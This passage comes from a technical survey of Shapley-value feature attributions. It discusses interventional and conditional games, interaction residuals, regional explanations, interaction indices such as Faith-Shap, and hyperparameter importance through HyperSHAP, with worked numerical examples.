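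*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" when features are correlated, because it presents correlations as causal effects. This objection applies only if the user reads the scores causally. Kumar and colleagues (2020) had pointed out that some researchers want an attribution to credit features that influence the model only indirectly. For example, a model might exclude a sensitive attribute but use features correlated with it. The conditional game can reveal this indirect influence, while the interventional game gives the excluded attribute a score of zero.

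In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and then set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures.

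The conditional game did better in their second test. They used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. The conditional scores ranked more of the 40 genes near the top because they could be nonzero for genes that the lasso had dropped. But interventional scores spread credit in a similar way when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. An analyst who wants to spread credit over correlated features can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the game.

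Michiels and colleagues imagine a risk model that returns x1 and ignores a correlated feature, x2. In a court, x1 is a record of reoffending and x2 is race, and a defendant needs to know that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate and x2 is obesity, and a patient would want to know that losing weight could lower the risk. Correlation alone doesn't justify that advice, which is only good if losing weight lowers the heart rate.

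Michiels and colleagues propose splitting each conditional score into two parts. When a feature joins, the direct part is the effect of fixing its value without updating expectations about the features that are still unknown. The dependent part is the effect of then updating those expectations. In the linear example, the parts are:

| Feature | Direct part | Dependent part | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
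| x1 | 1 − a/2 | 3a/2 | 1 + a |
| x2 | 3 − 3a/2 | a/2 | 3 − a |

The direct parts stay in the ratio of the coefficients, 1 to 3, at every correlation. But they differ from the interventional scores and add up to 4 − 2a instead of 4.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that observational data alone can produce spurious associations that users easily misread. It measures each feature's importance with the other known features set by intervention. This requires a causal model of the features, and Michiels and colleagues note that practitioners often don't have one.

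The interventional game is the better choice for the narrower question of whether the model combines features, because its residuals are zero for every additive model. But when inputs are strongly correlated, a large residual may come from the model's behavior on combinations of inputs that never occur.

### Probability and log-odds

The interventional game can also have an interaction that depends on the scale of the output. Take a model that returns a probability,

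f(x1, x2) = sigmoid(−3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose an analyst explains the input (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0), so that unknown features are set to 0. In log-odds, the quantity inside the sigmoid, each feature adds 2 to every coalition and the game is additive. In probability, the first feature to join adds 0.22 and the second adds 0.46. The interaction term is 0.24 and the scaled residual is 0.23.

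Even the sign of this interaction depends on the constant in the formula:

| Constant | Probability with none, one, both known | First contribution | Second contribution | Interaction term | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.22 | −0.24 | 0.23 |

The coefficients are the same in all three rows. The features seem to reinforce each other when the constant is −3, because the sigmoid is getting steeper, and to replace each other when it is −1, because the sigmoid is flattening out.

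The probability scale is still valid. If a bank rejects applicants whose probability of default is above 0.5, neither feature in the first row leads to a rejection alone, but the two together do. Log-odds are better for understanding how the model combines its inputs, but a user who cares about the decision may need the interaction in probability.

### Learning a scale on which the game is additive

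For other models the right scale may not be obvious. Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes learning it from the worths. The method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, looks for an increasing transformation T and transformed scores γ_i that

minimize Σ μ(S) · (T(v(S)) − Σ γ_i)²

The outer sum runs over coalitions, the inner sum over their members, and μ(S) is the KernelSHAP weight. The algorithm alternates between using isotonic regression to find the best increasing transformation for fixed scores and using least squares to update the scores for a fixed transformation. The least-squares step keeps only the largest scores, up to a number the user sets, and sets the rest to zero. The squared scores must add up to 1, which prevents the trivial all-zero solution.

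No strictly increasing transformation T can remove the interaction in x1 + 2·x2·x3. Since x2 and x3 are each worth 0 alone but 2 together, additivity would require T(2) = T(0) + T(0) = 0, which equals T(0). But such a transformation can make the conditional game for x1 + 3·x2 at a correlation of 0.5 additive, by mapping its worths of 2.5 (x1 alone), 3.5 (x2 alone) and 4 (both) to 1, 1.5 and 2.5.

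These experiments concern a model's overall performance rather than single predictions. The value of a coalition was the R² of a linear regression refitted with only the features in that coalition. The correlation between neighboring features ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the number of relevant features ranged from 2 to 15, out of 15. Stronger correlation made the learned transformation more curved, even when every feature was relevant. With few relevant features, the transformation broke into segments with different slopes, and it was clearly nonlinear even with two relevant features and no correlation.

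She concludes from this last case that irrelevant features alone can destroy additivity. In a large sample they can't, because when the features are uncorrelated, each relevant one adds a fixed amount to R² and each irrelevant one adds nothing. The curvature probably comes from the small samples, since the setup She describes has only five rows per feature. In samples that small, independent features are correlated by chance, and irrelevant ones still raise R².

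On Boston housing data, She defined the worths first as negative squared error and then as an exponential function of it. The ordinary Shapley values changed sharply. Distance to employment centers went from a minor feature to the leading one, and several features' values became negative. The new method gave almost the same scores for both definitions. This is largely by design, since the fit uses only the order of the worths, which the exponential function preserves.

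This flexibility means the method can also remove real interactions. With two features, some increasing transformation makes the game additive whenever both single worths are positive and the pair is worth more than either feature alone. This is true whether the features replace each other, reinforce each other or do neither. The learned transformation therefore shows that some scale makes the game nearly additive, but not that the original interaction was an artifact. Users who care about the original scale still need to know about the interaction.

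### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Another approach splits the model differently, so that correlation doesn't appear as interaction. The Hoeffding decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, splits the model into a constant, functions of single features, functions of pairs and so on. When the inputs are independent, these parts are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two parts has mean zero over the data. Their variances then add up to the model's variance.

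When the inputs are correlated, the variances of the parts no longer add up to the model's variance. In the linear example, the parts x1 and 3·x2 have variances of 1 and 9. Their product averages 3a, so the model's variance is 10 + 6a, and the 6a belongs to neither part alone.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality. A pair's part must be orthogonal to every function of just one of its two features, but the parts for x1 and x2 may be correlated. Splitting the linear model into x1 and 3·x2, with nothing for the pair, meets this condition at every correlation. The −4a appears in the conditional game because the formula for the game's interaction terms gives the Hoeffding parts only when the inputs are independent.

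Ferrere and colleagues work out the decomposition for inputs that are all 0 or 1. Their building blocks resemble the Fourier terms used earlier, but they are functions of the feature values instead of the coalitions:

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · p_S(x))

Here χ_S(x) is 1 if an even number of the features in S equal 1 and −1 otherwise, and p_S(x) is the probability of the values those features have in x. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree 80% of the time. The ordinary term for the pair is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so it averages 0.6. The adjusted term is 0.625 when they agree and −2.5 when they differ, so it averages zero, both overall and when we hold either feature fixed.

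This decomposition is unique if every combination of inputs has positive probability. Real data often violates this condition. For example, a categorical variable is usually coded as several columns, exactly one of which equals 1. Many decompositions then fit equally well, and Ferrere and colleagues select one by penalizing large coefficients. They acknowledge that there is no agreed best choice.

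In practice they keep only the terms for single features, or for single features and pairs. They call the remainder the reconstruction error, which includes both the omitted higher-order terms and any error caused by the penalty. They report the share of the model's variation over the data that the kept terms reproduce. On a dataset of variants of a fluorescent protein, single-feature terms reproduced 97% of a tree model's variation but only 72% of a neural network's. Both models used the same data, so the gap reflects differences between the models or in how well the penalized fit worked. On another protein dataset, the terms for single features and pairs together reproduced only 66% of the variation for both types of model. The resulting feature rankings were close to those of SHAP, although the comparison for neural networks used one test input per dataset.

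*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses a geometric method to handle overlapping features in neural networks. An orthogonal projection of x1 + 3·x2 onto x1 gives (1 + 3a)·x1, and one onto x2 gives (3 + a)·x2. These are the inflated single-feature effects of the conditional game, and adding them counts the shared part twice. An oblique projection onto x1 moves parallel to x2 instead of perpendicular to x1, so it removes 3·x2 and leaves x1. The oblique projection onto x2 moves parallel to x1 and leaves 3·x2. At a correlation of 1, x1 and x2 have the same direction, and the split is no longer unique.

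For a network, the method runs the data through twice per feature, first with every other feature set to its average, then with only that feature set to its average. The activations just before the final layer define the two directions for the projection. This gives each feature a curve that shows its contribution at every value. Caicedo and colleagues call the rest of the prediction the interaction residual.

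The paper tests the method on an additive function of five features, one of which had no effect. The recovered curves matched the true ones closely, with an average R² of 0.989. KernelSHAP reached 0.966 on the same test, and Integrated Gradients 0.922. The paper doesn't report correlating the inputs, so this is weak evidence that the method handles dependence better. Another test, on nine real datasets, measured how well each method's feature ranking predicted the effect of setting features to a baseline. The new method beat KernelSHAP on four datasets, lost on four and tied on one, while Integrated Gradients was best or tied for best on all nine.

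In the additive test, the curves reproduced 97.5% of the variation in the network's output. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the remaining 2.5% to the interaction residual, although the true function contains no interactions. The network may have learned some interactions by mistake, or the projection may have missed part of the single-feature effects. The researchers tried using the size of the residual as a diagnostic in preliminary experiments, but found it difficult to interpret.

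## An office occupancy model: a high residual and what to do about it

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues computed residuals for a model that predicts whether an office is occupied. They trained a decision tree of maximum depth 3 on 75% of a dataset of 20,560 records, using only light level and hour of the day. On the held-out records the tree had a ROC-AUC of 0.991, meaning it gave a random record from an occupied office a higher probability of occupancy than a random record from an empty one about 99% of the time. They then explained the tree's predictions for 1,000 held-out records with the interventional game, using 50 background records to fill in unknown features.

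In one cluster of records, light scored close to zero but had a large residual. One of these records has a light level of 320 at hour 10:

| Known features | Expected probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light | 0.40 |
| hour and light | 0.01 |

(The paper's text gives the prediction as 0.25, but only the 0.01 in its figure fits the contributions it reports.)

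Light raises the expected probability by 0.16 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.24 if it is added second, so its score is the average, −0.04. The hour raises it by 0.01 if added first and lowers it by 0.39 if added second, for a score of −0.19. At hour 10, learning the light level takes the expected probability from 0.25 almost to zero, but a user who saw only the scores would conclude that the tree predicts an empty office because of the hour and that light hardly matters.

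The contributions have opposite signs because, at a light level of 320, the tree predicts a low probability of occupancy at some hours, including hour 10, and a high one at others. These probabilities average 0.40.

The two-feature formula gives light a scaled residual of

0.40 / (2·√(0.16² + 0.24²)) = 0.69

which is close to the two-feature maximum of 0.71. The hour's is 0.51.

### What the warning adds

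From the residual, the user can tell that −0.04 doesn't mean "light is unimportant", but not that light pushes the prediction toward "occupied" on its own and toward "empty" at this hour. With two features, an analyst can instead report both contributions, as Oh proposes, which takes no more space than a score and a residual. A summary is more useful when there are many features.

The experiment shows that the residual is large in a case where we can see the score misleads. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the warning would change anyone's mind. Kumar and colleagues call for a study with human participants, because practitioners may misunderstand residuals just as they misunderstand Shapley values.

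They also did not compare the residual with other warnings, such as the standard deviation over joining orders, which is 0.20 for light. They argue that a comparison needs a clear objective and that none exists here. But one could test, for example, whether a warning identifies the records for which adding up the scores badly predicts the worths of coalitions, or the records that users misjudge.

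Some evidence suggests that users misjudge Shapley values. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kumar and colleagues cite this study for the finding that users have misconceptions about what Shapley values represent and what they can do with them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) looked at a related difficulty. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% said they ran into conflicting explanations of the same model in their daily work. Practitioners therefore notice the conflicts, but they may not know what causes them.

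### Why explanation methods disagree

In the office record, three common attribution methods give different values for light because its contribution depends on the order in which features are added. Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages the model's output over the others. It gives +0.16, light's contribution when it is added first. Permutation importance replaces one feature with random values and measures the effect. A version for single records gives −0.24, light's contribution when it is added last. SHAP gives −0.04.

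Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, express all three methods in the same terms. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) If m(T) is the interaction term of coalition T in the interventional game, then for feature i:

- Partial dependence gives m({i}).
- SHAP gives Σ m(T) / |T|.
- Permutation importance gives Σ m(T).

Both sums run over all coalitions T that contain i. Partial dependence therefore leaves interactions out, SHAP divides them among the features involved, and permutation importance gives each of those features the full amount. The terms for light are 0.16 alone and −0.40 together with hour, so partial dependence gives 0.16, SHAP gives 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, and permutation importance gives 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24. If the model has no interactions, only m({i}) is left and the three methods agree.

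Laberge and colleagues measure how far a model is from this case by its "lack of additivity", which depends on both the model and the background data. They accept any measure that meets three conditions:

- It is zero if the model is additive over a box that contains the background data.
- When the features are independent, it is a weighted sum of the variances of the interaction terms, with no negative weights.
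- A feature that enters the model additively doesn't affect it, unless that feature is correlated with features that interact.

One such measure is the cost of exclusion:

average over records of (Σ m(T))², summed over coalitions T of two or more features

The cost of exclusion is the mean squared error from predicting with only the average output and the single-feature terms. For the office record, the sum is −0.40. Another measure is the squared gap between partial dependence and permutation importance, summed over the features and averaged over the records. With independent features, the cost of exclusion counts each interaction once, while the second measure counts an interaction among k features k times, because the interaction appears in the gap for each of them.

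When features are independent, the three methods agree on every record only if the model has no interactions. Agreement on a single record is weaker evidence that it has none. For example, all three methods give zero to the switch in Huang and Marques-Silva's first classifier, even though the switch interacts with both other features.

The gap is still a warning that takes little computation. The analyst needs only the worth of each feature alone, the worth of all the others together, the average output and the prediction. With ten features, that is 22 worths instead of 1,024. Laberge and colleagues recommend showing the three methods side by side whenever an analyst explains a model using the whole dataset as background.

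### Splitting the records into regions

A model with strong interactions overall may have weak ones within some regions of the input space. Laberge and colleagues look for such regions with a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree (for "functional decomposition"). Starting from the whole dataset, the algorithm tries splitting on different features and thresholds. For each split, it recomputes the lack of additivity in both subsets, using only the records in each subset as background. It keeps the split with the lowest total, then repeats this within each subset. The analyst explains each record using the records in its region as background.

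Kumar and colleagues did not split their office data, but their numbers are enough to work out what splitting would do. Suppose that splits on hour isolate the hours at which the tree responds to light as it does at hour 10. Within that region the hour has no effect, so light contributes the same amount whether it is added first or second. Suppose instead that splits on light isolate the levels at which the tree responds to the hour as it does at 320. Then only the hour has an effect. The table assumes that the other feature has the same distribution within each region as in the full background.

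| | All records | Hours like 10 | Light levels like 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Prediction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Light score | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Hour score | −0.19 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Length of each residual | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Both splits remove the conflict, but they lead to opposite explanations. The office looks empty because of its light level when compared with records from similar hours, and because of the hour when compared with records with similar light levels. Both explanations are true, but the user needs to know which region the record was compared with to make sense of either.

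The choice of split can matter a lot in an audit. In the admissions rule, splitting by department gives the rejected woman a gender score of −1 and a department score of 0, and splitting by gender swaps the two scores. Both splits bring the lack of additivity to zero, so the measure can't be used to choose between them. After a split by gender, every applicant's gender score is 0, and an auditor can see the discrimination only by comparing the regions.

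### How much disagreement the splits remove

Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on six public datasets, including census income, bike rentals and California house prices. They trained 60 random forests and gradient-boosted tree models and fitted nine FD-Trees to each, using three measures of lack of additivity and depths of 1 to 3.

A smaller disagreement isn't enough to show that the method works, because outputs usually vary less within a small region, which shrinks all the scores and the gaps between them. Even random splits reduced the disagreement. The researchers therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary regression trees, which choose splits that make the model's outputs within each region as similar as possible. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement more, which is good evidence that FD-Trees find regions with weaker interactions.

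The choice among the three measures mattered less. It made a significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons, and in all 7 the gap between partial dependence and permutation importance gave the best results.

The bike rental data provides an example of a useful split. In a random forest that predicts hourly rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among ten features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree made its first split on this feature. The regional explanations then showed demand peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. On the census data, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people, and the model used age differently in the two groups.

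Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the method to the other source of conflict covered earlier, the choice between the interventional and conditional games. An analyst can choose splits that reduce interactions or splits that bring the two games closer together. They tested both on the bike data, learning the regions on training records and measuring the remaining disagreement on test records:

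| Disagreement | Model | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining first or last | gradient-boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Joining first or last | neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Joining first or last | random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Interventional or conditional game | gradient-boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Interventional or conditional game | neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
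| Interventional or conditional game | random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The percentages are relative to the disagreement without any splits. The table has no random splits for comparison. Random splits also reduced disagreement in the earlier tests, so part of the drop here is probably not due to the choice of regions.

GRANITE can also leave interactions between two features in place and split the data only to remove interactions among three or more. With this setting, it splits the bike data only on working day. An analyst can then plot the joint effect of hour and temperature for each kind of day, instead of dividing the records further until that effect disappears.

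### Grouping records by which features matter

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses regions to replace Shapley values altogether. Its method, R-LOCO, trains one model on all the features and, for each feature, another model that leaves it out. For every record, it calculates how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. It then clusters records for which similar features matter and explains each record by its cluster's average feature importances.

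They tested it on models whose relevant features they knew. The simplest had six independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1:

f(x) = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

Leaving out x6, they checked for each record whether each method's top two features were the two the model used. R-LOCO found 97% of the relevant features, compared with 53% for LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, and 41% for Shapley values. On two more complicated models, R-LOCO found 86% and 67%, compared with 30% and 44% for Shapley values.

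The 41% is hard to explain. When x6 ≤ 0, the Shapley formula scores x1 and x2 at ¾ of their values and x3 and x4 at ¼ of theirs. An unused feature therefore outranks a used one only if its value is more than three times as large. With uniform inputs, exact Shapley values should find about 80% of the relevant features, while random guessing among the five candidates would find 40%. R-LOCO's advantage on this model is probably much smaller than the reported figures suggest.

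Shapley values give unused features some credit because x6 is unknown in some coalitions. We can still use Shapley values and remove this credit by splitting on x6. Within the region x6 ≤ 0, the scores are then x1, x2, 0 and 0.

Amoukou and Brunel also compared R-LOCO with SHAP and FD-Trees on diabetes and California housing data. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data it did best for the top three features, but FD-Trees did slightly better when more features were set to zero. The test favors R-LOCO because R-LOCO's importances also measure the increase in error when a feature is missing, while SHAP explains the model's output whether or not it is accurate.

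Clustering by importance can also miss a reversal like the one in the office model. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. Both features have a squared importance of x2² in both cases, so the clustering can't separate records for which x2 has opposite effects. They suggest also clustering on the signed change in the prediction.

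### What the regions cost

Anyone using regional explanations has to understand several sets of scores and the rules that define the regions. Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, each with its own ranking of the features. Laberge and colleagues accept that describing the model faithfully takes this extra effort.

The number of regions needed depends on the kind of interaction. If x3 can only be −1 or 1, a single split turns 2·x2·x3 into two additive models, −2·x2 and 2·x2. If x2 and x3 are uniform between −1 and 1, cutting the range of x3 into K equal parts leaves 1/K² of the interaction's variance. Two regions leave 25% and eight leave 1.6%, but no number of regions removes it completely. The problem is worse with many smooth interactions. In data from a simulated robot arm, where the effect of each joint angle depends on the others, Laberge and colleagues still found disagreements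 after dividing the records into eight regions.

Each split also leaves fewer records for estimating the averages. FD-Trees and GRANITE learn their regions from a sample, because memory use grows with the square of the number of records. Laberge and colleagues used 600 records, an average of 75 per region with eight regions. GRANITE's default settings allow regions with as few as 20 records.

With samples this small, a different draw can produce different regions. Laberge and colleagues refitted their trees on ten random samples of each size. The first split was very stable on the census and bike data, but it needed larger samples to stabilize on the other datasets. They consider 600 records reasonable for all six datasets, although the robot arm data could have used more. Later splits also varied from model to model, even on the bike data, where every tree split first on working day.

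Scores can jump at the border between two regions even if the model's output doesn't, because nearly identical records on either side get explanations based on different averages. Laberge and colleagues warn users not to interpret these jumps as jumps in the model. Such jumps would be awkward for a bank if two similar applicants compared the reasons for their rejections.

Instead of using regions, an analyst can group the features that interact. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* extends the analysis of disagreement to groups of features, such as patches of pixels in an image. In the office model, light and hour would form one group with a score of −0.23. This group has no other feature to interact with, so its residual is zero, but the score no longer measures the effect of light alone.

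## Tuning a learning algorithm: how much each order of interaction explains

Regions and groups both reduce the interactions an explanation has to deal with. An analyst can also leave the game as it is and measure how much of it the scores capture. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this for games whose players are hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

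In their tunability game, the worth of a coalition is the best validation performance that a search can reach by changing only the hyperparameters in that coalition:

v(S) = max over configurations λ of performance(λ for members of S, default values for the rest)

A search over more hyperparameters can always leave the extra ones at their defaults, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel each other out, but interaction terms can still be negative. For one transformer, the initial learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction, because tuning either one gave a similar improvement.

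A second game, called ablation, explains a single tuned configuration by starting from the default and switching each coalition's settings to their tuned values. For the same transformer, it assigned most of the credit to the learning rate, because the optimizer had tuned the learning rate but not the momentum. A user who saw only the ablation scores would not learn that tuning the momentum could have had the same effect.

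### The share of a game that the scores reproduce

The Shapley-weighted R² measures the loss for the whole game instead of for one feature. Let fit(S) be v(∅) plus the scores of all the features in S, and let v̄ be the weighted average worth. Then

R² = 1 − Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − fit(S))² / Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − v̄)²

where both sums run over coalitions and μ(S) is the KernelSHAP weight. (Wever and colleagues leave out a constant factor, which cancels.) Unlike the scaled residual, R² weights coalitions in the same way as the fit that defines the scores.

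In the glove game, the six coalitions other than ∅ and N have equal weights. Their worths average 1/3, and the squared distances from that average sum to 4/3. The squared errors of the Shapley fit sum to 2/3, so R² is 1/2.

This calculation leaves out ∅ and N. In the definition that Wever and colleagues give, those two coalitions keep their infinite weight. This makes the denominator infinite whenever v(N) differs from v(∅), and R² then equals 1 for any scores that add up to the right total. To get a useful number, the analyst has to leave the two coalitions out or give them a moderate weight, and the choice matters:

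| Game | ∅ and N left out | Same weight as the others | A million times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glove game | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | −0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The negative value means that the Shapley scores predict the worth of the six middle coalitions less accurately than their average worth would. This is possible because the fit has to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. Wever and colleagues don't state which weight they used in their experiments, so their values may not be comparable with those in the first column, which follow the convention used below.

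### Scores for groups of features

An explanation can reproduce more of a game by scoring pairs, triples and larger groups of features, up to a chosen order k. A rule for assigning these scores is called an interaction index. These indices differ in how they handle interaction terms of more than k features, which have no score of their own.

Most of them start from the joint effect of a group S when the features in another coalition T are already known:

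Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over all coalitions L inside S

For a single feature this is the marginal contribution. For a pair it is the change in one feature's contribution when the other joins.

**Shapley interaction index.** Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens averaged these joint effects in 1999, with weights like those in Shapley's formula:

I(S) = Σ |T|! · (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T)

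The sum runs over coalitions T that contain no member of S. Single features keep their Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so adding scores for pairs usually breaks efficiency. The term m(U) for a group U adds m(U) / (|U| − |S| + 1) to the score of every group S inside U, so the index counts the same term several times.

**n-Shapley values.** Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore efficiency by correcting the smaller groups each time the order goes up. (The n in the name is the order, here called k.) Groups of k features get the score I(S). For a smaller group,

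Φ_k(S) = Φ_(k−1)(S) + B_(k−|S|) · Σ I(S ∪ K)

where the sum runs over all sets K of k − |S| features outside S, and B_1 = −½, B_2 = 1/6 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. At order two, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half of the scores of all its pairs.

**Shapley-Taylor index.** Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed this index in 2020. Groups smaller than k get only their own interaction term, m(S). Groups of exactly k features get

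Σ k · |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! · Δ_S v(T)

which divides every larger term equally among the groups of k inside it. The index is efficient, but it puts all of the higher-order effects into the top order.

**Faith-Shap.** Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the least-squares view of the Shapley value. They choose the scores up to order k that best reproduce all the worths, with KernelSHAP weights and an exact fit at ∅ and N. The solution for a nonempty group is

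m(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S| / (k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) · m(T)

summed over the coalitions T that contain S and have more than k members. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this least-squares type satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, address the corresponding least-squares problem for the Shapley interaction index, which they describe as long open.

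All four indices are linear and symmetric and give zero to any group that contains a null player. The next table shows the values they assign at order two with a single interaction term of size 1.

| Index | Three-way term: each feature | Each pair | Four-way term: each feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
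| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

The negative entries are corrections for having given the pairs too much. They don't mean that a feature lowers the output.

The glove game has terms of 1 for {1, 2} and {1, 3} and −1 for all three players. At order two, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values both give 1/6 to each player, 1/2 to each pair that can sell its gloves, and −1/2 to the pair with two right-hand gloves. These scores raise R² to 0.875, from 0.50 for the Shapley values alone. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each player, 2/3 to each pair that can sell its gloves, and −1/3 to the other pair, with an R² of 0.75. The Shapley interaction index has the same pair scores as Faith-Shap but keeps the Shapley values for the players, so its scores add up to 1.5 even though the gloves sell for 1.

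Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game with 11 workers. One worker alone achieves 0, and a team of s workers, for s of at least 2, achieves s minus 0.2 for every pair in it. A team of five or six achieves 3, but all 11 together achieve 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives every worker and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule. Tsai and colleagues consider Faith-Shap's explanation better, and it is for larger teams, but Shapley-Taylor's score of 0 is correct for a worker alone.

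### How many orders the tuning games need

Wever and colleagues computed Faith-Shap explanations of every order for tunability games from four benchmarks. They plot R² at each order but don't tabulate the values, and they conclude that R² is already close to 1 at order three on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tunes | Datasets or tasks | Hyperparameters | Scores up to order three | Scores at full order |
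|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD1 | training of transformers and image classifiers | 4 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| lcbench | neural networks | 20 | 7 | 63 | 127 |
| rbv2_ranger | random forests | 20 | 8 | 92 | 255 |
| JAHS-Bench-201 | network architecture and training | 3 | 10 | 175 | 1,023 |

The last two columns show how demanding the test is. With four hyperparameters, an explanation of order three includes 14 of the 15 scores, so it is almost bound to fit well. The result for JAHS-Bench-201 is stronger evidence, because 175 scores reproduce nearly all the variation among about a thousand worths, though it rests on only three datasets.

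The full explanations contained many higher-order interactions, but these contributed little to the fit, and some may be noise. Wever and colleagues found each worth by trying 10,000 random configurations on a surrogate model, which predicts performance without training anything. On one dataset, searches with 1,000 configurations or fewer gave unstable explanations, with higher-order interactions that faded as the search grew. In the 2026 version of the paper, they prove that if the surrogate's error is at most ε, a Shapley value is off by at most 2ε, because each contribution is a difference between two worths. They state the same bound for interactions, but a pair's joint effect combines four worths, so its error can reach 4ε.

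The finding about order three doesn't show that single scores are enough. Wever and colleagues tested those scores in a separate experiment, where they tuned only the two hyperparameters with the highest scores for each of several lcbench datasets. Choosing the two by Shapley values from the tunability game generally, though not on every dataset, led to good accuracy sooner than choosing them by fANOVA, a standard tool that measures how much of the variance in performance comes from each hyperparameter.

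This procedure could fail when hyperparameters are redundant. Suppose that tuning A, B or both improves accuracy by 1 point, and that tuning C always adds 0.4. A and B then score 0.5 each, and C scores 0.4. Tuning the two with the highest scores, A and B, gains 1 point, but tuning A and C would gain 1.4. Pair scores would reveal the redundancy, since A and B have an interaction of −1.

### When an explanation is exact

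Bordt and von Luxburg prove that a high enough order removes the loss completely. Suppose a model is a sum of functions that each use at most k features. In the interventional game, the n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor scores and Faith-Shap scores of order k are then equal, and they recover the model's output exactly as a sum of such functions. The same holds in the conditional game if the features are independent.

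In the interventional game, a function of the features in S creates interaction terms only for S and groups inside it, so a model that is a sum of functions of at most k features each has no terms above order k. Each index gives a group its own term plus shares of the terms above order k, so for such a model each group's score is just its own term. The uncorrected Shapley interaction index doesn't have this property, because its score for a single feature still includes half the term of every pair containing that feature.

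For k = 1, the theorem implies that interventional SHAP is exact for models without interactions, even if the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with the default version of KernelSHAP on a generalized additive model trained on census data about commuting. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Such a plot can also show behavior that a single explanation misses. In f3 = x1 + x2 + x3 + 1 − x2², the score of x2 at (1, 1, 1) did not show that the output falls there as x2 rises. The scores of x2 over many inputs do show this, because they trace the curve 1 + x2 − x2². If the model has interactions, the points scatter. In x1 + 2·x2·x3, the score of x2 is x2·x3, so inputs with the same x2 get different scores when x3 differs. For a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts income from ten features, the scores for age scattered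 widely at order one and formed a clean curve only at order ten.

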